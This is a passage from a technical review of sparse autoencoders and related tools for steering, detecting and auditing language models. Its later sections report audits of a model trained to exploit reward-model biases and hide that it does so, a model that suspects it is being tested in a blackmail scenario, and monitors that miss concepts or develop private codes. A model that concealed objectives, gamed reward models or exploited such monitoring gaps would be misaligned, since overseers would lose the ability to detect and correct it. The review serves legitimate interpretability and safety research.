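| Less toxic text, Gemma 2 2B | 62.5% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | 38.2% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Sentiment, Gemma 2 2B | 38.5% | 42.5% | 44.8% | 50.0% | 50.5% |

Groups this large have little advantage over a probe for detection, but these results suggest they can still be worthwhile for steering. On a third task, which tested how models handle conflicting knowledge, the best group for Gemma 2 2B did no better than the difference of means. All the groups required labelled examples, so using the SAE does not reduce the need for labelled data. Toxicity and sentiment are common in training text, and Liu and colleagues did not test concepts that an SAE was known to lack.

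### Cleaning a vector with an SAE

A difference of means can pick up accidental differences between the two sets of examples, such as topic or length. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE to reduce this noise. They rank latents by the difference between their average values in the two sets, relative to their variation within each set. They multiply the values of the top latents by a factor m, decode, add back the SAE's reconstruction error, and compute the steering vector from these altered activations.

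On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate for all six concepts tested, by 2 to 16 percentage points. For sycophancy, the gain over the unsteered model rose from 18 to 24 points with difference of means, and from 10 to 22 with a probe direction. With 50 test prompts per concept, a 2-point improvement amounts to one reply, and the researchers tried 35 combinations of m and the number of latents, so the smaller improvements may be due to chance. The method also needs an existing SAE for the model and a search for good settings.

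It is a doubtful remedy for a concept the SAE has lost. For difference of means, the cleaned vector equals

original vector + (m − 1) × Σ Δz_j d_j

where the sum runs over the selected latents and Δz_j is the difference in latent j's average value between the two sets. Zhao and colleagues used values of m from 10 to 100, so the second term can easily dominate. If the selected latents share sarcasm between them, this strengthens the signal. If sarcasm is mainly in the remainder, the method amplifies whatever else distinguishes the examples, such as complaints about delays. The engineer should compare the cleaned vector with the original on new messages before using it.

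### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the behaviour no longer depends on an instruction or on an edit while the model runs. LoRA reduces the computing needed, but it scored little more than half as well as prompting on *AxBench*. Training all the weights takes much more computing, so Yang and colleagues did it for only 20 of their 500 concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte, citing earlier research, point out that fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training. It makes most sense for a behaviour that the company wants in every reply and that a prompt can't produce reliably.

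## Adding wanted concepts by supervised training

Users can work around a concept missing from the dictionary with prompts, steering vectors or fine-tuning, without changing the SAE. They can also add the concept to the SAE by training some of its units on labels, while the other units represent concepts learned without labels. They can then read and steer both kinds of concept through the same SAE code.

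### Pruning an SAE and adding units

Kulkarni and colleagues followed their audit of the CLIP SAE with a repair called a concept bottleneck SAE, or CB-SAE. It has four steps:

1. Score every latent for interpretability and steerability, as in their experiment with the blank white image.
2. Add the two scores and delete the latents with the lowest sums. Kulkarni and colleagues kept 30,000 of the 65,536, because keeping fewer raised the average scores but hurt reconstruction.
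3. Find the concepts on the user's list that are not the label of any kept latent.
4. Add one unit for each of these concepts, which comes to about 2,170 for the VLG-CBM list, and train only the new units.

Nearly 900 of these concepts did label latents in the original SAE, but only ones that the pruning deleted.

A wrong label can stop a concept from getting a unit. Two of the kept latents are labelled "toiletries", but they made LLaVA answer "kitchen" and "strawberry". The repaired SAE therefore cannot steer towards toiletries unless another kept latent does so, yet step 3 counts the concept as present and adds no unit for it.

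The new units have their own encoder matrix E and decoder matrix D. If z′ is the code of the kept latents, W′_dec their decoder and b the SAE's offset, then

c = E(x − b)

x̂ = W′_dec z′ + D TopK(c) + b

Each entry of c is the value of one added unit. TopK keeps the five largest, so at most five added units contribute to each reconstruction.

Training needs no labelled images, because a small CLIP model scores each image against the name of each concept. Let c_k be the list of unit k's values over a batch of images, and y_k the list of CLIP's scores for concept k on the same images. After normalising both lists, Kulkarni and colleagues cube every entry and minimise

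L_int = −Σ_k (c_k³ · y_k³) / (‖c_k³‖ ‖y_k³‖)

This loss is lowest when each unit's values rise and fall with CLIP's scores. Cubing gives the clearest examples more weight, since a value three times as large as another becomes 27 times as large.

The third loss, for steering, passes the reconstruction back through the concept encoder to get ĉ = E(x̂ − b), then applies the same formula to ĉ and CLIP's scores. Each loss updates different weights, and the kept latents stay frozen throughout.

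| Loss | What it compares | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, ‖x − x̂‖² | The reconstruction and the activation | E and D |
| Agreement with CLIP | The units' values for x and CLIP's scores | E |
| Cycle | The units' values for x̂ and CLIP's scores | D |

The cycle loss rewards reconstructions from which the encoder can still detect the right concepts. It trains for steering only indirectly, because training never involves increasing a unit's activation and measuring the effect on LLaVA's output. The same training method can therefore work for different downstream models, but the decoder gets no information about which directions those models respond to. Including the loss improved steerability by 2.9%.

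The reconstruction loss also trains the added units to make up for the 35,536 deleted latents. When the researchers set latents to zero one at a time, those below average on both scores mattered about four times as much for reconstruction as those above average on both. A unit named "mansion" may therefore also carry information unrelated to mansions. Overall reconstruction remained good, with CLIP classifying 73.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly from the repaired SAE's reconstructions, compared with 74.1% from the original's.

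### Where the gains come from

The table gives average scores for LLaVA-1.5. The steering test here sets one latent or unit to a high value and all others to zero, then compares LLaVA's answer with the label.

| Latents or units | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
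| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |
| Units for the whole list, without an SAE | 0.308 | 0.238 |

Most of the improvement comes from pruning, which leaves the kept latents unchanged but raises average interpretability to 0.238 by removing low-scoring ones. The added units raise it only to 0.244, and they slightly lower the steering average. Removing the lowest-scoring half of any list raises its average score, so these gains are little evidence about missing concepts.

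The row for the added units is more relevant. They are more interpretable than the kept latents but steer less well, though still better than the original SAE's average latent. Kulkarni and colleagues note that the added units must represent concepts the SAE had failed to learn, which are probably harder. Steering with the units for "trees" and "mansion" made LLaVA give exactly those answers, but the unit for "canine" produced "computer" and the one for "paper clip" produced "pole". A user who searches the repaired SAE for "canine" will therefore find a unit with that label, but it steers the model to a different concept.

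The published averages don't compare each added unit with the best original latent for the same concept, whatever that latent's label, so they don't measure what users gained. If the original SAE already had a good dog latent labelled with a breed name, for example, the "canine" unit may have added little.

A user who needs only the listed concepts could also do without the SAE. The last row of the table is a version with a trained unit for every VLG-CBM concept and no unsupervised latents. It is more interpretable than the CB-SAE, and steers better than the original SAE but worse than the CB-SAE. The CB-SAE's advantage in steering comes from the kept latents, which the researchers selected partly for steering well.

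The paper reports average gains of 32.1% for interpretability and 14.5% for steering across three downstream models. The steering figure is too high. For one of the two LLaVA models, steering improved by 7.3% on one test and 6.8% on the other, but the paper gives the average as 14.0%, which is roughly their sum, instead of about 7%. Correcting this lowers the overall steering gain to about 12%. Most of that comes from the other LLaVA model, LLaVA-1.5, since the gain for the image generator UnCLIP was only 2.1%.

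Kulkarni and colleagues also report improvements when they start from TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but their counts of dead latents are inconsistent. These SAEs had only 12,571 and 8,637 alive latents, so any 30,000 latents kept from either one must include many dead ones. Yet the paper lists no dead latents in the repaired versions.

### CLIP as teacher and examiner

CLIP models supply the training targets for the added units and are also used to score their interpretability. If CLIP confuses stripes with zebras, a unit trained to copy CLIP will do the same, and a test based on CLIP may score it highly. Kulkarni and colleagues reduced the overlap by training with a smaller CLIP model than the one they tested with. They repeated the test with other models that match images to text, including two versions of SigLIP2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. The CB-SAE scored higher than the original SAE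 every time. With the most favourable scoring model, the average score rose from 0.220 to 0.347.

These checks mainly confirm the effect of pruning, because about 93% of the units in the CB-SAE are latents kept after pruning. Separate scores for the added units would be more informative. The judges may also share some of CLIP's mistakes, since they learned from images and captions in much the same way. Annotated photographs would give a more independent test. For example, Klotz and colleagues' pairs of edited bird pictures could show whether a unit for a breast pattern stops activating when only the pattern changes.

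### Reserving latents for an ontology

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, add concepts without pruning. They reserve one latent for each concept in an ontology, a fixed list of kinds of fact, and leave thousands of other latents free. They first train the SAE without labels to reconstruct activations, then train the whole SAE with three extra losses.

The first is an alignment loss. If s_j is the value of reserved latent j and r is the correct concept, it is

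L_align = −log(exp(s_r) / Σ_j exp(s_j))

The first loss falls when the correct latent is more active than the other reserved ones. The second penalises correlations between reserved and free latents, so that the free ones don't encode the same concept. The third trains a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the correct latent's value.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, each with six facts: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. At layer 6, the right reserved latent was the most active for every kind of question. When they phrased the questions in new ways, it was still the most active 91% of the time.

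They then tried to swap concepts. For instance, they asked where someone went to college but added the decoder direction of the "major" latent to the activation. The swap counted as a success only if the model named that person's actual major. The success rate was 84.7% when they multiplied the direction by 2 (the abstract says 94.8%) and 23% when they multiplied it by 10. Most failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer, such as "Geography" for someone who had studied physical therapy.

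Without the second loss, the right latent was still the most active on 69% of newly phrased questions, but only 4.6% of swaps succeeded. The researchers attribute the failed swaps to the concept leaking into the free latents. A CB-SAE has no comparable loss, and its kept latents are frozen, so they may still carry part of a concept that has a new unit.

A harder task required two steps, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" With 20 relations, the right latent was always the most active at both steps, yet at most 7.9% of swaps succeeded, compared with less than 3% for an ordinary SAE. The researchers attribute the failures to the edit changing only one position in one layer, while the model works out the answer from many earlier tokens.

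They also tested the method on a longer list of 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts about real people, places and works. The right latent was the most active for 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of questions with new phrasing or new people, compared with about 1% for guessing. Two relations with only four and six example entities did noticeably worse, so a concept with few examples can be hard to add even with labels. The study did not include swaps.

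The alignment loss makes the reserved latents compete, which suits questions about exactly one fact. This is a limitation for the company that wants to detect sarcasm, because a customer's message can be sarcastic, angry and about a refund at once.

### Guided SAEs

A guided SAE allows several concepts at once by giving each reserved latent its own yes-or-no target. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, limit every latent f_i to values between 0 and 1. If y_i is 1 when concept i is present and 0 when it is absent, their extra loss for C concepts is

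L_c = −(1/C) Σ_i [y_i log f_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − f_i)]

They add this to the reconstruction loss with equal weight. The labels apply to tokens, but if only the whole text is labeled, every token in it gets that label. An engineer could therefore use messages marked as sarcastic without marking individual words.

The researchers trained guided SAEs on activations from Llama 3 8B, using labels for toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. The best single latent in a guided SAE classified examples with an average accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.70 for an SAE trained on the same data without labels. The unguided SAE needed 41 latents on average to match one guided latent.

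They also measured how well the SAE isolates a concept in one latent. If a₀ is the accuracy of the best latent and a₁ the best accuracy after removing it, part of their score is

2(a₀ − a₁)

This equals 1 if one latent classifies perfectly and the others do no better than chance. The guided SAEs averaged 0.29, up from 0.02. Guidance created a better latent for the concept, but the 0.29 average implies an a₁ of roughly 0.7, so other latents still detected the concept about as well as the best latent in the unguided SAE.

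Supervised training can also add concepts to an existing SAE. Härle and colleagues continued training a public SAE on a few million tokens, far fewer than the 8.5 billion in its original training. The best latent's accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.83 for toxicity and from 0.64 to 0.76 for private information. However, the SAE's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score fell from 0.991 to 0.976 with toxicity added, and to 0.897 with 24 kinds of private information added.

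For steering, they compared guided SAEs with several other methods. DiffVec, in the table below, is a steering vector computed from labelled examples. Each score is an average of how well the output met the goal and how good its language was.

| Method | Less toxic | More Shakespearean | Both | Less private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
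| Unguided SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The guided SAE matched or beat DiffVec on every task, with its largest lead on private information. On tasks with several concepts, it also adjusted the strength of each edit based on how strongly the concept was already present. A probe could provide the same information for an ordinary steering vector, so it isn't clear how much of that lead comes from the guided decoder directions.

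### Supervised dictionaries for image generators

Several projects in 2026 applied supervision to image generators, with different amounts of unsupervised learning. *CASL* (2026) first trains an SAE without labels, then learns a linear mapping between selected latents and human-defined concepts. This suits a concept that is spread across several latents, but the mapping cannot recover a concept that the SAE has lost altogether.

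El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, drop unsupervised learning. They assign ten numbers to each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", and set them to zero for any prompt without that concept. They then train the remaining values and a decoder together to reconstruct the representations of about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Replacing the numbers for brown hair with those for blond hair changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including in combinations absent from training. Other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. The version they tested has no encoder, so it can't detect concepts in new inputs, and it has no free latents for discovering other concepts.

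In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results when they tried to stop image generators from drawing particular objects. They used two unsupervised SAEs and two supervised ones, including a guided SAE. The SAEs located the objects reliably, but steering with them often damaged the picture. For horses, weak edits left part of the animal and strong ones caused severe distortions, whether or not the SAE had been supervised. The edits pushed activations outside the range the generator normally produces.

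Cassano and colleagues got cleaner pictures by using the latents only to find the object. Wherever a horse latent fired strongly, they replaced the activation with one from a horse-free part of the same image. This beat the best earlier SAE method for removing objects by an average of 3.82 percentage points.

### Why not train a probe and a steering vector?

All the methods in this section need labels or a model that can supply them. Anyone who has those could train a probe to detect the concept and compute a vector to steer with. An added unit in a CB-SAE amounts to such a probe and vector. Its value is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, like a linear probe's output, and its decoder direction is a steering vector. To steer, Härle and colleagues add only the decoder direction to the model's activations, without running the activations through the SAE's decoder.

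The separate tools are simpler. Adding a probe for one more concept leaves the existing probes unchanged, while further training of a guided SAE can worsen its reconstruction. Probes on raw activations have also been hard for SAEs to beat. The amount of labelling needed may be similar, though, because, as Härle and colleagues point out, someone with an ordinary SAE also needs labelled examples to find the right latent reliably.

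The main argument for supervised units is that one dictionary can serve both known and unknown concepts. A sarcasm probe detects only sarcasm, while a dictionary with a sarcasm unit also shows which other latents are active on the same message. An engineer might then discover that the sarcasm unit mostly fires on complaints about delivery. But an ordinary SAE and a separate probe, run side by side, provide the same information, so the extra training is justified only if adding the concept to the dictionary works better than using the two together.

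*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, raises the concern that a direction from a probe may affect unrelated concepts when a network's representations overlap. Training a concept alongside the rest of the dictionary could reduce that overlap. The best evidence is that swaps succeeded much less often when Yang, Guo and colleagues removed their loss against correlations, but this compares two versions of the same method. They compared the method with a probe only on the two-step task, where the reserved latents did better but still succeeded less than 8% of the time. The reserved latents were also trained on the answers, while the probe was trained only on the names of the relations.

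The other half of the argument is that the dictionary can still discover unknown concepts. Guided SAEs seem to keep this ability. Guidance changed the score by only about 0.01 in either direction on a general test of how well the best single latent classifies text. The CB-SAE's pruning is riskier because its interpretability score depends on how well a latent matches the user's list, so it may delete latents for unlisted concepts. Users who want to make discoveries can avoid this risk by keeping the original SAE and adding units beside it.

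For sarcasm alone, the engineer should use a probe and a steering vector. Supervised units make more sense for a company that already monitors its chatbot with an SAE and wants a few dozen more concepts in the same display. Even then, the company should compare each unit with a probe trained on the same examples.

### Does the model use what an added unit represents?

Supervised training optimises a unit to fit the labels, whether or not the model represents the labelled examples as one concept. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their training produced the one-to-one match between latents and relations, and that this match may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information.

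However, labels can't make a reserved latent match a concept unless the activation contains information the latent can read. At GPT-2's first layer, the same training gave the right latent only 24% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The information a latent uses may also be an accidental cue. In one guided SAE, the third-best latent for Shakespearean style fired on words such as "shall" and still separated the two styles reasonably well.

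Successful swaps are better evidence that the model uses a direction. The "university" latent has the same decoder direction for everyone, so the direction can't contain the name of a particular person's university. The later layers have to combine it with information the model has stored about that person to give the right answer. Making a chatbot sound sarcastic is a weaker test, because a vector that only promotes sarcastic words could do it.

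Even a successful swap shows only that the model can respond to the direction when someone adds it. To test whether the model normally relies on the direction, the engineer can remove it while the chatbot answers sarcastic customers. If the chatbot starts to take "Great, another delay" as praise but handles sincere messages as before, it was probably using that direction to recognise sarcasm. As a control, the engineer can train a second unit on the same messages with shuffled labels and remove its direction too. If that impairs the chatbot's replies as much, the first result is weak evidence that the chatbot used the original direction to recognise sarcasm.

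## SAEs in use for discovery and auditing

People doing discovery or auditing often don't know which concept to look for, unlike an engineer who wants a sarcasm detector. A company may want to learn why customers cancel after talking to its chatbot, or whether the chatbot has picked up a bad habit that nobody thought to test for. An SAE offers thousands of candidate concepts without anyone having to list them. But if the dictionary lacks the concept that answers the question, the results won't show that it is missing.

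### Known and unknown concepts

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if simpler methods work better for known ones. They count a concept as unknown if the user can't name it beforehand as the answer to the question, so it may still be an ordinary idea. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts which headlines people click on.

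They sort earlier results along this line:

| Task | Does the user name the concept? | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept in text | Yes | Worse than probes on raw activations |
| Steering a model towards a concept | Yes | Worse than prompting and fine-tuning |
| Removing a model's knowledge of a topic | Yes | Negative |
| Finding concepts that predict an outcome | No | Better than other methods |
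| Explaining how a model produced an output | No | Found steps that were hard to foresee |

They argue this is because there are good alternatives to SAEs for known concepts. Anyone who can name a concept can train a probe for it or ask for it in a prompt, but neither method produces a list of concepts nobody has thought of.

Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts. They point to recent successes, including Arad and colleagues' work on choosing latents by their output, and say SAEs look better when cost is taken into account. They also accept that someone who considers detection and steering the most important problems could agree with how they sort problems and still see little reason to invest in SAEs.

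Some of the contrast in the table may, however, come from how the two groups of results are scored. A detection benchmark lowers an SAE's score for every concept the SAE fails to detect. Discovery studies mostly count how many of the returned findings hold up, so a missing concept doesn't lower the score.

### Finding what predicts an outcome

The main example of discovery is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed for texts that come with an outcome, such as headlines and their clicks. It has three steps:

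1. Turn each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers with an existing model, and train a TopK SAE on these vectors.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents. An L1 penalty sets most of the weights to zero, which leaves a short list of predictive latents.
3. Show a language model texts that activate each latent on the list and have it name the concept. Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks".

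The method generated hypotheses about what predicts engagement with headlines, the party of speakers in the US Congress and the ratings in restaurant reviews. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three baseline methods. One hypothesis was that direct questions to the reader lower a headline's engagement, and another was that Democrats are more likely to criticise tax breaks for the wealthy. The method also used less than a tenth of the compute of recent methods that rely on a language model throughout, because one pass through the SAE gives the values of all latents for a text.

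Movva and colleagues prove a bound that explains when a predictive latent leads to a predictive hypothesis. Let Y be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let Z be 1 when the latent fires, and C be 1 when the text has the concept in the latent's name. The separation score of the latent is the difference in average outcome between texts where it fires and texts where it doesn't:

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

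S(C) is the same difference for the named concept. The bound is

S(C) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[C = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Suppose a latent fires on a tenth of headlines and matches the named concept with precision and recall of 0.9. Then δ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the latent separates headlines by 0.20, the named concept must separate them by at least 0.09.

This bound covers only existing latents, so it gives no guarantee about a concept that strongly predicts clicks but has no latent. Step 1 trains the SAE without click data, so a phrase that doubles clicks but appears in one headline in 50,000 is no more likely to get a latent than an equally rare phrase with no effect.

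### Why incomplete dictionaries still give true findings

Gaps in a dictionary do not make its other latents wrong. Peng and colleagues also point out that users can check a discovered concept without the SAE. Once step 3 has produced the description "mentions being surprised", a language model or a person can mark the headlines that fit it and test whether they get more clicks.

The check can work even when a latent misses many examples of its concept. A surprise latent that fires on only 40% of surprised headlines, perhaps because of feature absorption, is a poor detector, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. But the latent may still be predictive enough to reach the shortlist and be named correctly. The marking then covers all surprised headlines, including those the latent missed.

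*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a rare test in which researchers knew what there was to find. They added a few texts with unusual combinations, such as economics with conservative views, to 990 ordinary ones. Pairs of latents that unexpectedly fired together often revealed these combinations. A language model that read the same texts could not find them reliably, and its success depended on the order of the texts. Movva and colleagues also used artificial datasets with known answers, on which HypotheSAEs beat the other methods by at least 0.06 in F1, a score that falls when a method misses something.

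### What the missing concepts cost

Suppose customers cancel for three independent reasons: the chatbot is sarcastic, it asks for the same details twice, and it misstates refunds. The company's dictionary holds 60% of the relevant concepts, about the share of London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found latents. If each reason has a 60% chance of being in the dictionary, regardless of the others, the chances are:

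| Reasons in the dictionary | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.6³ = 21.6% |
| Exactly two | 43.2% |
| Exactly one | 28.8% |
| None | 0.4³ = 6.4% |

The company therefore has a 93.6% chance of being able to find at least one true reason, but only about a one in five chance of being able to find all three. In 72% of cases, its list will at best be true but incomplete. For a 95% chance of containing all three reasons, the dictionary would need to contain 98.3% of the relevant concepts.

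Gaps in real dictionaries are unlikely to be independent, since dictionaries tend to lack rare concepts. If a dictionary always held either all three reasons or none, the chance of holding all three and the chance of holding at least one would both be 60%. The figures also depend on the regression selecting every relevant latent and the language model naming each one correctly.

A missing concept can also make a true finding misleading. Suppose customers cancel because the chatbot is sarcastic, which happens mostly when they ask about late deliveries, and the dictionary has no latent for sarcasm. The latent for late deliveries will then predict cancellations, and marking the conversations by hand will confirm the link. But if the company responds by speeding up deliveries, it will not have fixed the sarcasm. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified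 Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that the regression can account for other variables, but only those the researcher can already name.

The user can at least estimate the total loss by comparing how well the latents predict the outcome with how well the original vectors do, as Movva and colleagues suggest. If the vectors explain 30% of the variation in cancellations and all the latents together explain 20%, the SAE has probably lost something relevant. The comparison doesn't show what the SAE lost. It also doesn't count a concept as lost if it survives only as a mixture of other latents, because the regression can use the mixture even though nobody could name it.

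A partial list of concepts may be good enough for the company. Peng and colleagues mention a study that used SAEs to analyze human ratings for training chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic replies. That finding is useful even if the dictionary lacks other concepts. But a partial list isn't enough for someone who wants to know that a model has no dangerous property.

### Silent latents in an audit

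An auditor who finds a latent for deception active in a model's answers has a lead to follow. An auditor who finds none has learned much less. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the SAE would reveal such an objective 60% of the time. If it reveals nothing and never gives false alarms, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

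If an SAE would reveal the objective only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 18%. Auditors rarely know which kind of SAE they have, because they can't measure its coverage of an objective they haven't thought of.

Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective, so an audit of the model can be checked against a known answer. The objective was to please reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, audited a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This model's training text included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and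 to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditors were AI agents. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases of reward models; finding only its odd habits did not count. An SAE trained on general text did not reliably help the agents in any version of the test. It had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports mentioned no latent for the idea that connects those biases.

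In earlier tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one whose data did not. Similarly, in the refusal experiment, a chatbot's SAE needed chat data to learn a good refusal latent. This dependence on training data is a bigger problem in an audit, because the auditor would have to include the right documents before knowing what the model is hiding. An auditor with access to those documents could also search them directly. Agents that could search only the early training text found the Oxford study almost at once.

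### SAEs in Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic uses SAEs mostly after another method has found something suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers start from a transcript with worrying behaviour and look for important latents active in it, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then use those latents to monitor other transcripts, though a probe could be used instead because the concept is known by then.

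This work is slow because even a short transcript produces thousands of latent activations, many of them related to grammar or particular words. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, researchers compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups of latents.

Anthropic also trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. So a concept may seem to be missing because an ordinary SAE processes one token at a time. The averaged latents lost some detail, however. A language model picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using them, compared with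 95% using ordinary latents.

### What circuit tracing leaves unexplained

Circuit tracing estimates how active latents affect each other and the model's output. The result is an attribution graph, in which arrows lead from the input through the latents to the output. Some versions use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of one part of the network from its input.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the audit of Opus 4.6. The model had to solve a sum with a tool for running code, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a latent for "ends in 91" was already active before the tool returned its result, so the model had apparently computed the sum in advance. That latent influenced the answer more than the latent for the tool's result did.

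The graph also needs an entry for the remainder, x − x̂, called an error term. If a later part of the network reads the activation x along a vector w, then

w·x = w·b_pre + Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·(x − x̂)

The sum has one term for each latent, followed by an error term. Arrows lead out of an error term but not into it, because the method can estimate the error's effect but can't identify its source.

If the toy SAE loses its sarcasm latent and can activate only one latent, the sarcastic review (1.3, 1.5) activates the complaint latent, which reconstructs (0, 1.5) and leaves an error of (1.3, 0). A later layer that reads sarcasm along (0.6, 0.8) would get a total signal of 1.98, with 1.2 from the complaint latent and 0.78, or 39%, from the error term. An auditor would see that no latent accounts for an important part of the signal.

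With two active latents, praise and complaint reconstruct the review exactly, so the error term disappears and the graph attributes the whole signal to them. Sarcasm is still missing from the dictionary, but the graph doesn't show this. So although a large error term is a good reason to distrust an explanation, a small one doesn't establish that the dictionary has the right concepts.

### Translating activations into text

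In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to break models down completely and towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss more. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve and use monitors that inspect activations. One way to inspect activations is to translate them into text.

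The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does this with two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the original activation. The text replaces the SAE's code, so there is no fixed list of latents that could lack a concept.

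In the hidden-objective test, agents with an NLA could identify the objective without access to the training data. The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the model that had been trained on them, an advantage the SAE did not have. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a similar success with models that others had trained to conceal a secret word. They translated the difference between each altered model's activations and the original's into text, and recovered the word for most of the models.

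An NLA can still leave out a concept. Like an SAE, it is trained on reconstruction error, and its descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, so mentioning a concept that contributes little to the activation earns little reward. The NLAs in the study explained 60–80% of the variance. Their results also depended on the layer. In the hidden-objective model, NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

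Another experiment showed that an NLA can easily miss something the model plainly represents. In a scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers used the NLA to translate 50 random tokens from each reply, and the suspicion showed up in the translations for fewer replies than in the model's own writing. Even the translations of tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

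NLAs also produce false claims, often about details of the model's input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur over several tokens. Descriptions can be false even when reconstruction is accurate. In artificial tests described in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the two halves of the NLA developed private codes, in which false wording carried the information needed for reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in their own NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction.

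An auditor who switches from an SAE to an NLA gets a far larger vocabulary but also a new kind of error. Translating every token with an NLA becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, whereas an SAE can process much more text. It makes sense to use NLAs to form hypotheses about a few suspicious passages, then test each hypothesis with a probe, an edit to the activations or a search of the training data.

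### Going back to neurons

The other alternative uses no trained dictionary. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the model's state, so a layer's neurons together account for its output exactly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap choose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

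Without a remainder, no information is lost, but a user may still not find the concept. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both for a Gospel author and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so searching the descriptions for that name would miss it. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. Users have the same difficulty finding a concept spread across many neurons as one spread across many latents.

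The number of neurons to examine is also large. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model on each token, its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Examining only the strongest neurons again leaves a remainder, which may contain a rare concept.
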